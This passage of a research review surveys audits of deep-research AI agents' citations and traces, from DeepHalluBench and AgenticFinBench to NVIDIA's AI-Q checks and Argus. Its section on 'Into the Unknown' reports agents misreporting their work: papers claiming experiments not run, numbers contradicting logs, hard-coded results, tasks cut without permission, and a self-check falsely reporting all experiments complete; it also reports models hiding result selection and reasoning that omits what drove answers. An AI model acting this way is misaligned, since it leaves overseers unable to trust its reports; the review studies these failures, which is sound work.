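The audits give OpenAI almost the same score but differ by more than 30 points on the other two products. A stricter judge would have lowered all three scores, so strictness can't be the main reason. A more likely reason is that the two groups were judging very different material. Du and colleagues found 111 supported citations in an average Gemini report, while Venkit et al. found about two. The products may have written much shorter answers to DeepTRACE's simpler questions, or the browser scripts may have missed most of the citations. Venkit et al.'s Gemini score is also uncertain,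 since they give it as 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text.

PwC's low scores need another explanation, because some of its questions came from DeepResearch Bench. Models released in 2025 and 2026 are unlikely to be much worse at citing than those of early 2025. The rules for pairing and scoring probably account for part of the gap. The agent software may also contribute, as LangChain's score of 33% with GPT-5 suggests that a capable model can cite badly in the wrong software.

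Models cite differently inside and outside the vendors' products. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared conversations on the chat platforms with tests that the researchers ran on the models directly. Grok cited 1.8% of the pages it retrieved on its platform, but Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% in the tests. A home-made agent's score is therefore weak evidence about the citations that a customer of OpenAI or Google will see.

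Auditors don't agree on what a claim should match. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators compare the sentences of a report with the notes that the writing agent received from its sub-agents, and their instructions don't require them to open any web pages. This helps identify which agent made a mistake. But if a source says that sensors cut leakage by "up to 18%" and a sub-agent's note drops "up to", the sentence "sensors cut leakage by 18%" would pass.

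### Newer models

The evidence on models from later in 2026 is narrower. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven research agents on one specialised task, finding up to 20 papers published before 2005 and extracting data on how a heart protein binds calcium. Each agent ran five times. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't invent any references. But the data Opus 4.8 extracted matched the experts' data only 40% of the time, and the rate for GPT-5.5 was 37%. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers on the experts' list. The match rates measure agreement with the experts rather than with the cited pages, so they aren't directly comparable with PwC's scores, but here too the agents gave unreliable facts alongside real references.

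Models do better when asked for something narrower, such as an exact quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to support medical claims with word-for-word quotations, and software checked whether each quotation appeared in the source. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 supplied a genuine quotation for about 98% of their claims, compared with 34% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim, but a reader can check a quotation much faster than a whole page.

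In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) found that the model's references were easier to verify when it used more reasoning effort. An audit that runs a model at low reasoning effort may therefore underrate it.

### The KPMG report

Bad citations can embarrass the firm that publishes them. In October 2025, KPMG, one of PwC's main competitors, published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations, found errors in the report, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the *Financial Times* then verified them. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 after UBS, the NHS and others said that its claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

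GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report accurately identified a real source. Another 28 pointed to a real source but garbled its title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to match to a source. Of the 33 sources that could be identified, 12 supported KPMG's claim, seven supported part of it and 14 didn't support it. One claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. Another cited an article in which the "agents" were human employees.

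Only one of the five citations with accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 with garbled references. Checking only the references would have flagged those 11 and approved two citations that didn't support their claims at all.

Nobody has shown that a deep-research agent wrote the report. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool was used, because the citations paraphrase titles throughout and sometimes give a topic as the author, which people rarely do. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

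By the time KPMG withdrew the report, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero had found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. One of its false claims was that the airline Emirates has a mobile chatbot called Sara that can change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant and can't change bookings. While the report was online, an agent could have repeated the claim with a link to KPMG's page and passed all three of PwC's tests. According to Ding and colleagues, no current benchmark traces a claim from its citation to the source passage and then checks whether the source is reliable.

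## Audits of the full record of a research run

Citation audits start from the finished report, so they can only find errors that are visible in it. If an agent drops one of the user's conditions while planning, or opens the best source on the subject and ignores it, every citation may still be sound. An auditor needs the trace, the full record of the run, to find these errors.

### Four kinds of failure

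Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited the traces of six deep-research agents. They divide each run into rounds of planning, searching and summarising, with the report as the last summary. They use "hallucination" more broadly than most researchers, for four kinds of failure:

- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that its sources don't support. If nothing it retrieved supports the claim, this is a fabrication. If only the cited pages fail to support it, this is a misattribution.
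- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but makes too little use of it.
- **Intent:** the agent's plan ignores a condition, such as "full-time" in a search for jobs, or departs from what the user asked.
- **Propagation:** the agent bases a later step on an earlier hallucination.

The leak-sensor example shows how these can combine. Suppose a sub-agent makes a grounding error by noting that the utility cut leakage by 18% "across its network", when the page describes a pilot in four older districts. The error propagates when the coordinator reads the note and plans a search for the cost of fitting a whole network with sensors. The search finds a real budget from another city. The coordinator weighs this cost against an 18% cut in all leakage, and the report concludes that the sensors would pay for themselves in six years.

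The budget in the finished report has a correct citation, and its arithmetic is right. A citation check might catch the sentence about 18%, but it would count as one bad sentence among many. The trace shows that a search, a calculation and the recommendation all depended on that sentence.

### How the audit finds them

Commercial agents rarely provide structured logs, so Zhan and colleagues wrote programs that reconstruct each run from the web page where the product displays its work. They checked the results by hand. A language model then splits the user's question into separate requirements, the plans into individual actions and the summaries into individual claims.

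To find grounding errors, the audit compares each claim in the report with the pages it cites, and each claim in an intermediate note with everything the agent has retrieved. A small entailment model makes the first pass and a larger language model handles the harder cases. If a cited page doesn't support a claim, the audit searches the other retrieved pages to tell whether the claim was misattributed or fabricated. An intermediate note that the retrieved pages don't support may be a reflection on something the agent established earlier, so the audit accepts it if it agrees with claims that have already passed.

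Neglected evidence is harder to define. The audit groups retrieved passages by meaning and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. A group counts as used if at least one of its passages supported a claim. Each unused group then receives a penalty:

Penalty = S × N ÷ R

Here S is the size of the ignored group, R is its rank (1 for the most relevant) and N is the number of less relevant groups that the agent used. If an agent ignores a group of 12 passages ranked second and uses five groups ranked below it, the penalty is 12 × 5 ÷ 2 = 30. If it ignores a group of three passages ranked tenth and uses one group ranked below it, the penalty is 0.3. The final score is the total penalty divided by the worst possible total, so it runs from 0 to 1.

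To audit the planning stage, a language model reads each action together with the question, the earlier actions and the relevant findings so far. It marks actions that depart from the request or build on a hallucinated claim. The audit also matches actions to the requirements they address and counts any requirement without an action as neglected.

The part of the audit that checks claims against sources matched the correct labels 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and 87.3% of the time on a harder scientific test. Evidence for the other parts is weaker. Two annotators labeled about 8,800 items from 20 runs, and Zhan and colleagues used these labels to improve the audit over three rounds. The audit then performed well on the same 20 runs, but that doesn't show how it performs on new ones.

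### Six agents on difficult questions

The test set, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions meant to provoke errors. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on a large pool of questions and kept the 75 that produced the most hallucinations. They made another 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, so that the question no longer had an answer. The rates below are therefore probably higher than users would see with ordinary requests.

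| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (0 to 1) | Actions off the request | Neglected requirements | Actions built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
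| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce (open source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Grok's website doesn't display its plans, so nobody outside the company could fill in the last three columns.

The first two columns add up to 22 to 23% for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen. The agents differ much more in failures that a citation audit would miss. OpenAI's agent neglected 4% of the users' requirements, while Gemini's and Perplexity's each neglected more than 18%. Salesforce's agent scores best for using evidence, but Zhan and colleagues suspect this is because it retrieves less.

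Half of the questions had a short correct answer or, in 25 cases, no answer. Salesforce's agent had the highest overall score on these, 40%, because it declined to answer most of the time. It was right on 80% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. Gemini never identified a question as unanswerable. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on each kind.

The last column of the table counts propagation only in planned actions, where it looks rare. Zhan and colleagues also looked for claims that follow from an earlier hallucinated claim and linked them into chains. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. These links are possible dependencies, since two claims can overlap without one having caused the other.

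The agents also relied heavily on what they found first. They used far fewer of the passages retrieved late in a run, even when those passages were more relevant. If this holds generally, a correction found late in a run is less likely to reach the report than an error found early.

A related finding is less certain. Among highly relevant groups of passages, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. Zhan and colleagues interpret this as a preference for information that many sources repeat, but part of the gap may come from how they measured it. A whole group counts as used if it contains one useful passage, and a large group has more chances to contain one.

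### Separating what the agent found from what it already knew

Some of the fabrications in this audit may be facts that the model remembered from training rather than retrieved. The software in *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a search log into a graph with nodes for the question, every search and the final answer, plus a separate node for the model's prior knowledge.

There are four types of arrow. The first runs from the question to a search that addresses one of its conditions. The second runs from a search to a later search or an answer that uses what it found. The third runs from a failed search to the agent's next attempt. The fourth runs from prior knowledge to anything that comes neither from the question nor from an earlier result. The software handles each name, date and number in the answer separately. If a report on leak sensors gave a price of $400 and no search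 had returned that price, the arrow to "$400" would start at prior knowledge.

Ordinary code extracts the searches and detects failures such as blocked pages. A language model then draws the remaining arrows, one search at a time. Compared with 100 graphs drawn by people, the software scored 0.86, where 1 means it found every arrow and added no wrong ones. The lowest score with other language models was 0.81.

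Sang and colleagues applied this to 1,350 runs by five agents, and the graphs varied widely. On BrowseComp, MiroThinker typically made around a hundred searches and built chains 26 steps deep, while Tongyi DeepResearch with a small Qwen model made about six searches and built chains two steps deep.

They then scored each graph on three points: whether the evidence had the right shape for the question, whether the searches behind the answer covered the question's conditions, and how much the answer relied on unchecked prior knowledge. If each discovery determines the next search, the evidence should form a chain. If the agent can check each condition separately, most of the evidence should lead straight to the answer. Given one correct and one incorrect run by the same agent, the combined score ranked the correct run higher about 85% of the time, which was better than an LLM judge reading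 the raw log.

In some exceptions, the answer was wrong but the graph was tidy, because the agent had gathered coherent evidence about the wrong person or thing. In others, the graph was poor because the agent relied on memory, but the answer happened to be right.

The prior-knowledge node receives whatever the software can't trace, so a remembered fact, an invented one and a retrieved one that the software overlooked would all get the same arrow. An auditor has to look beyond the trace to tell the first two apart.

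### First the trace, then the world

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) added this step in *AgenticFinBench*. They gave 230 financial questions, taken from real users' requests, to 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. They then checked each factual claim in the 4,140 answers twice.

In the first stage, an auditing model checks whether the trace supports the whole claim, including its qualifiers. Evidence can be retrieved text, tool output, or calculations whose inputs appear in the trace, but not the agent's own reasoning or plans. In the second stage, the model checks the claim against reliable material in the trace. If that material is insufficient or contradictory, the model also checks outside sources, prioritizing official documents.

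| Outcome | Does the trace support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | True, false or unresolved |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | True |
| Unverified | No | Unresolved |
| Hallucinated | No | False |

Zhou and colleagues use "hallucinated" only for the last row. If they had applied it to every ungrounded claim, between 43% and 91% of the claims they flagged would have been false alarms, because the second stage confirmed them. The fabrication rates of 10 to 15% in DeepHalluBench therefore can't be read as rates of false statements, and these percentages can't be used to convert them because the questions and agents were different.

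An agent can have one of the two problems and little of the other. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, had a hallucinated claim in only 0.9% of its answers, but 14.8% of its claims were true statements with no support in the trace. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a harness called Pi, only 1.5% of claims were true but unsupported, while 41.7% of answers contained a hallucination. A reader who only wants correct facts would prefer GPT-6 Astra, though it would leave more to look up for an auditor who has to show where each fact came from.

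Much of this depends on the harness, the software around the model. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool calls in 57% of its answers when run in Codex and 6% when run in Pi. In a comparison of three models on three harnesses, the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in true but ungrounded claims, and the model explained 8.8%.

Some errors appear only when the auditor compares an answer with the trace. When asked about the toy company Pop Mart, Kimi K3 retrieved figures showing that the share price had fallen by about 17% since the start of the year, but it answered that the price had risen by 16.6%. Better search would not have helped, because the agent had already found the right information.

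On samples that financial experts also judged, the auditing model agreed with them 92% of the time at both stages, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The hallucination rate doesn't count errors that the agent copied from a source, although Zhou and colleagues deduct points for them.

### Papers that don't match their own logs

A trace matters even more when the agent produces its own evidence. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other institutions asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, chose the research directions and set the grading criteria. Each agent had to submit its paper, code and logs, and a grading agent running GPT-6 Astra inspected all three.

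Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common problems were a mismatch between the paper and the code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents failed on all of theirs.

These defects are mostly invisible in the paper itself. *Beyond fabrication* gives examples from the grader's notes, such as a paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. The reported numbers are plausible, so a reviewer who has only the manuscript has no reason to doubt them.

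*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo et al. that measured how much the records of the work improve an audit. Audits of the manuscript alone reached the right verdict 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, since half the cases were sound and half were flawed. Adding the records raised accuracy to 81.5%. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), probably an earlier version of that study, identifies four hidden flaws to look for, including choosing an unsuitable benchmark and letting test data leak into an experiment.

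The figure of 114 comes from a strict test, in which one failed criterion fails a paper. But lowering the requirement to 90% of the criteria would not have passed any more papers by the six weakest agents. The choice of grader matters more. When *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5, 12 passed, compared with six under GPT-6 Astra. Both graders ranked OpenAI's agents first, so GPT-6 Astra's good result doesn't seem to come only from grading its own work.

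Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs by hand to find out what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check of its own work. In 34, it noticed it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it, and in 21, it reduced the task without permission.

In a real run by Claude Fable 5, an early mistake carried through to later steps. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check for missing results, using the launch program's list of experiments instead of the original plan. This check reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete. The agent relied on that result in its later reviews, and the four missing experiments never ran.

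Other researchers have also found weak checking in multi-agent systems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,642 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The systems mostly wrote software or solved mathematical and general problems, so the frequency of each type may be different in research reports. DeepVerifier's developers similarly sorted 555 errors made by deep-research agents.

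### Can an auditor trust the agent's written reasoning?

A trace includes the agent's own account of what it was doing. A model may write that it chose a source because it was the most recent, when something else determined the choice. An auditor who reads that reasoning may then be wrong about why the model chose the source.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the results show that fluent reasoning can leave out what decided the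 answer.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that written reasoning is worth reading. *Beyond fabrication* describes a study by the research group Epoch AI in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' reports mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, but their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. An auditor can follow up an admission like that, but reasoning that describes a careful check is much weaker evidence, because the auditor still has to find out whether the check took place.

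Other parts of the trace don't depend on the agent's account. The harness records each search query, each tool call and the text that came back. If the agent never opened the utility's page, the record will show no visit to it, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, proposes attaching a "receipt" to every claim, a link to the specific evidence that supports it. A receipt, he writes, "does not say why the model answered, only on what". He also documents an incident in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of numbers alongside invented explanations. This is a single case, but a receipt for each statement would have shown that no evidence supported the explanations.

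Files that the agent creates need more caution than records kept by the harness. Two of the papers in *Into the Unknown* presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code. The message about 41 completed experiments did come from a program, but the agent had written that program, and it checked the wrong list.

The audits differ in how much they rely on written reasoning. *AgenticFinBench* excludes it as evidence. Zhan and colleagues compare claims with retrieved pages without relying on the reasoning, but their measures of intent and propagation depend partly on the plans that the products display. *SearchAtlas* gives the language model the agent's reasoning when the model draws arrows between searches. An arrow means that the second search uses something the first one found, though the agent might have known it anyway.

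That uncertainty hardly matters to someone checking whether the evidence supports a report, because they can see whether the page contains the fact. It matters more to a developer who wants to prevent the next error. If the agent read "up to 18%" and wrote "18%", the developer can use the record of tool calls to rule out a failed search, but not to find out why the model dropped "up to".

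## Checking citations with ordinary code: NVIDIA's AI-Q

A record of tool calls also makes it possible to catch one kind of bad citation without a language model. If an agent cites a web page, the page's address should appear in the results its tools returned. AI-Q, NVIDIA's open-source research agent, uses ordinary code to check this for every citation in a finished report.

### What AI-Q records and compares

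While AI-Q plans and researches, software between the model and its tools keeps a register of the web addresses the tools return during that session. For uploaded documents, the register holds a key such as a file name and page number. The entries come from the tools' output, so a model can't add an invented address just by writing it in a note.

When the report is finished, the software looks up each cited address in the register. NVIDIA lists five ways for an address to pass. The examples below are invented and show only the part of each address after the water utility's domain name.

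| Rule | Address a tool returned | Cited address that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, as written or in a standard form | /reports/leak-pilot | /reports/leak-pilot |
| Truncation: the cited address is the beginning of exactly one registered address | /reports/leak-pilot | /reports/leak-pi |
| Prefix: the cited address, in standard form, is the beginning of any registered address | /reports/leak-pilot | /reports |
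| Child path: the cited address is one level or more below a registered address | /reports/leak-pilot | /reports/leak-pilot/costs |
| Query subset: the cited address leaves out some of the settings after the question mark | /reports?id=7&lang=en | /reports?id=7 |

The last four rules presumably exist because models shorten addresses and drop parts of them. But the rules also let through addresses that no tool returned. Under the child-path rule, an agent could retrieve the page on the pilot and cite a nonexistent page about costs. NVIDIA's documentation for version 2.1 limits this rule to paths with at least two segments, probably so that retrieving a home page doesn't make every address on the site pass. The documentation for the 2.2 release candidate doesn't mention the limit. The software is also lenient about page numbers in uploaded documents, so a citation to the wrong page may pass.

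If a citation fails, the software deletes it and records the reason, for example that the address is not in the register. A second step deletes unsafe or unreliable links, including those from 16 link-shortening services and those that end in an ellipsis. The software then renumbers the remaining citations. It outputs the cleaned report, a list of the deleted citations with reasons, and a list of the ones it kept. NVIDIA doesn't list the matching rule among the recorded details, so an auditor may have to repeat the comparison to tell an exact match from a loose one.

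NVIDIA describes deleting the citation but doesn't mention deleting the sentence it was attached to. A claim with an invented source would therefore stay in the report without a citation, and renumbering the remaining citations would remove the gap in the numbers that might have alerted a reader. Readers would have to open the list of deletions to discover the problem.

### Changes between versions

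NVIDIA added the check in version 2.0, a complete rewrite of AI-Q, according to its *Change Log*. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, it always ran on both short answers and long reports. The 2.2 release candidate, from July 2026, leaves it on by default for long reports but lets the operator switch it off. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* now describes it as "not an unconditional workflow stage". The step that deletes unsafe links runs whether or not the check is on.

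NVIDIA has also renamed the product NVIDIA Deep Researcher Agent, so the same check may appear under either name. Anyone who relies on the check needs to know which version produced the report and whether the check was on. The documentation gives no figures for how many citations the check deletes or how many bad ones it misses.

### A citation that passes and is still wrong

An exact match guarantees that the agent's tools returned the cited page's address during the run. The agent may not have read the page, because a search tool can return an address with only a title and a short extract. The looser rules guarantee only that the tools returned a similar address. None of the five rules involves comparing the page with the sentence that cites it.

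Suppose the leak-sensor draft cites the trade magazine's article about customers' own pipes as the source of its 18% figure. A sub-agent's search returned that article, so the software finds an exact match and lists the citation as valid, regardless of whether the article supports the figure.

This is a serious gap, because most of the citations that failed PwC's audit had working links.

### Invented addresses and dead ones

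The usefulness of a check like AI-Q's depends on how often models invent addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania measured this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published in April 2026. Their software requested each address and counted it as broken if the server didn't respond or returned any error other than "access forbidden", which often means only that the site is blocking automated visitors.

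They then looked up each broken address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link had died. If it had no copy, they called the address hallucinated, meaning it had probably never existed.

The method can overcount or undercount invented addresses. It counts an address as invented if the page vanished before the archive saved it, or if the agent read the page but mistyped its address. Some websites answer every request with an ordinary-looking page, so the method would count an invented address there as working. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but the first two errors would make the rates for invented addresses too high.

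The results below cover 23,269 addresses in reports and answers that Du and colleagues had already collected for DeepResearch Bench.

| System | Addresses | Broken | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
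| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Together, the two deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with search. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's did better than most of the ordinary models. The evidence that deep research itself leads to more invention therefore comes from one product. Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect either system, but they suggest that Gemini's agent may have blended the addresses of several pages into a plausible new one, while OpenAI's may have been restricted to pages it had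 visited.

Separating the two kinds of broken link helps a developer choose a remedy. The archive had no record of any of the broken links from the four smaller OpenAI systems, which suggests that the models were writing addresses without taking them from search results. A register like AI-Q's would catch many such addresses, but it would miss most dead links, because a search engine can return the address of a page that has since disappeared.

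The study doesn't test AI-Q's check. DeepResearch Bench included output from NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, as the product was called before the rewrite, but Rao and colleagues excluded it because the pattern of its addresses looked anomalous.

All of these systems are now old. Almost all of the newer models' links worked in PwC's later audit, so invented links may have become much rarer in the best models.

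### Differences between fields

A second test used ExpertQA, a set of questions that specialists wrote in 32 fields. It covered 168,021 addresses from three newer models. The overall rate of broken links, which include both invented and dead addresses, was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

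Medicine came third, at 10.8%. Rao and colleagues call it consistently problematic, though this applies mostly to Claude, whose rate was 17.4% in medicine and 4.0% in mathematics. GPT-5.1's rate in medicine (7.1%) was below its own average.

For this test, Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the search tools' results listed in each response. The answers may never have cited some of these pages. The differences between fields may therefore reflect how quickly each search index goes out of date more than how often the models invent sources.

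### A tool that lets the model correct itself

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that performs a similar check. It labels an address as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to the same three models for 435 of the ExpertQA questions, so that the models could test their citations and replace the bad ones before giving each answer.

| Model | Broken links without urlhealth | Broken links with urlhealth |
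|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These are large improvements, though the final rates count only links that urlhealth could confirm as broken. It labelled another 10 to 20% of addresses as unknown, usually because a site blocked it. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open a sample of 600 unknown addresses from the earlier test, and 11% were dead. If the same share applied here, the true rates of broken links would be one or two percentage points higher.

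The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken. AI-Q avoids this problem because its software deletes failed citations without relying on the model.

The two checks also miss different mistakes. urlhealth can pass an address whose page exists but which the agent never retrieved, while AI-Q's check can pass an address that a search returned but whose page is now gone. A developer could easily run both, but neither checks whether the page supports the claim.

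### Pointers to exact characters

Even with a valid address, the reader must search a whole page for the relevant passage. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature of its programming interface that narrows the search. A developer supplies the documents, and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. When Claude cites a plain-text document, the response includes the quoted passage and its position in the source. In one of Anthropic's examples, the sentence "The sky is blue." starts at character 20, counting from zero, and ends just before character 36. For PDFs, the response gives page numbers instead of character positions.

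The software copies the quotation from the document, so the model cannot misquote it. Anthropic therefore guarantees that every pointer leads to a real place in the documents supplied. In a response Willison published, a sentence about rivals overtaking GPT-4 pointed to characters 288 to 531 of the source, a two-sentence passage.

For the leak sensors, the pointer would bring up the utility's full sentence, including "up to" and "preliminary figures from the manufacturer". The reader could quickly see that the draft had left these out. But a pointer can only lead to what the writing model received. If the model worked from a sub-agent's note, the pointer would lead to that note, which doesn't mention the manufacturer. The guarantee also doesn't mean that every claim has a citation. Anthropic tells programmers who use the feature for data extraction to check for missing citations.

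### A quotation and a hash

Character positions become unreliable if someone edits the page. Suppose that a month after the agent's visit, the utility corrects its figure from 18% to 11%. A reader who follows the link will find 11% and can't tell whether the agent misread the page or the page changed.

A hash can help to settle this. It is a short code that a fixed procedure calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one comma almost certainly changes it. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, produces a code of 64 letters and digits for a file of any length. Nobody can reconstruct the page from its hash, so an auditor also needs a stored copy.

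Bernstein, a program that schedules work for AI agents, keeps both, according to its *Research activities* documentation. When a research agent fetches a page, Bernstein stores the page and calculates its SHA-256 hash. Each claim in the report must have at least one citation with an exact quotation, the page's address or label, and the hash. Bernstein rejects the whole report if a claim has no citation, a quotation is empty, or the agent never fetched a cited source.

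An auditor can check the report months later without an internet connection. For every citation, the software finds the stored page, recalculates its hash and searches the page for the quotation. In Bernstein's sample output, someone has altered one stored page. The claim that depends on that page fails the check, and the software reports the mismatched hash. A second claim passes.

That check detects changes to the stored copy. To find out whether the utility has edited its live page, the auditor would have to download the page again and compare the hashes. A new date or advertisement would also change the hash, so if the hashes differed, she could compare the two versions to see whether the figure had changed.

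The software checks only whether the quotation appears on the page, and a model can choose a very short quotation. In the documentation's example, the quotation supporting the claim that Python "3.13 ships an optional free-threaded build" is only "free-threaded build". Those words would also appear on a page announcing that version 3.13 had no free-threaded build.

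## Argus: a shared graph of evidence and claims

Ordinary code can't judge whether a quotation supports a claim. The research agent in *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make this judgement and records the result in a graph. The researchers work at MiroMind, the company behind MiroThinker, and call the agent's output, an answer and its graph, "fully auditable".

### How Argus builds the graph

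Argus consists of a Navigator, which runs the investigation, and one or more Searchers. Both are trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. A Searcher works on a single query and returns its trace, including an answer. When it opens a page, it receives a summary made of extracts. It doesn't see the graph or the other Searchers' work.

The Navigator works in four steps:

1. It rewrites the user's question as one or more queries and gives each to a Searcher.
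2. It breaks the returned traces down into evidence and claims, and joins these with arrows for support or contradiction.
3. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverified, and sends out new Searchers where the graph is weak. For an unverified claim, it asks for an independent source. For a contradicted claim, it asks for an authoritative source that could settle the conflict. If no claim covers part of the question, it searches for that part directly.
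4. It repeats the second and third steps until it judges the graph complete or has used up its budget. It then clears its working notes and answers from the question and the graph alone.

Zhang and colleagues define the graph as:

G = (E, C, A), where A ⊆ (E ∪ C) × C × {+1, −1}

E is the set of evidence nodes, each holding a finding and the web address it came from. C is the set of claim nodes, which hold the Searchers' tentative claims, including their final answers. A is the set of arrows, each running from an evidence or claim node to a claim node and labelled +1 for support or −1 for contradiction. For the leak sensors, a +1 arrow might run from the utility's page to the claim "sensors cut leakage by 18%", and a −1 arrow from the university trial to the same claim.

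The Navigator learned in training to turn the arrows into labels by weighing the strength of the support, the variety of sources and any contradictions. It doesn't use a formula.

One example question in the paper asks who received a "special mention" in the acknowledgements of a thesis, which it identifies only through clues. A Searcher returned a name that fitted some of the clues. The Navigator labelled the claim unverified because no evidence covered the date of the thesis or two book chapters mentioned in the question. It then sent three queries: one to test the name against all the clues, one to find the date of that person's thesis, and one to look for other students who fitted. The thesis was from 2023, too late for the question, but the search for other students led to the right thesis and the right name.

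### Rewarding checks that improve the answer

Zhang and colleagues trained the Navigator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. For each attempt, the Navigator answers the question twice, once from the graph as it stood before verification and once from the graph afterwards. An LLM judge scores both answers, and the reward is:

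R = clip(R<sub>with</sub> + 0.5 × (R<sub>with</sub> − R<sub>without</sub>), 0, 1)

"Clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the answer scores 0.6 with verification and 0.4 without it, the reward is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. If the answer instead scores 0.8 without verification, the checks have made it worse, and the reward falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The extra term is meant to avoid crediting the Navigator for answers that would have been correct without verification. But it doesn't work for perfect answers, because the reward has an upper limit. A score of 1 with verification earns a reward of 1, whether the score without it was 0 or 1. The term therefore affects the reward only when the judge gives the verified answer partial marks.

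The reward also has no term for the accuracy of the arrows. The training software rejects graphs in the wrong format, but a wrong arrow lowers the Navigator's reward only if it leads to a worse answer.

### Results on eight benchmarks

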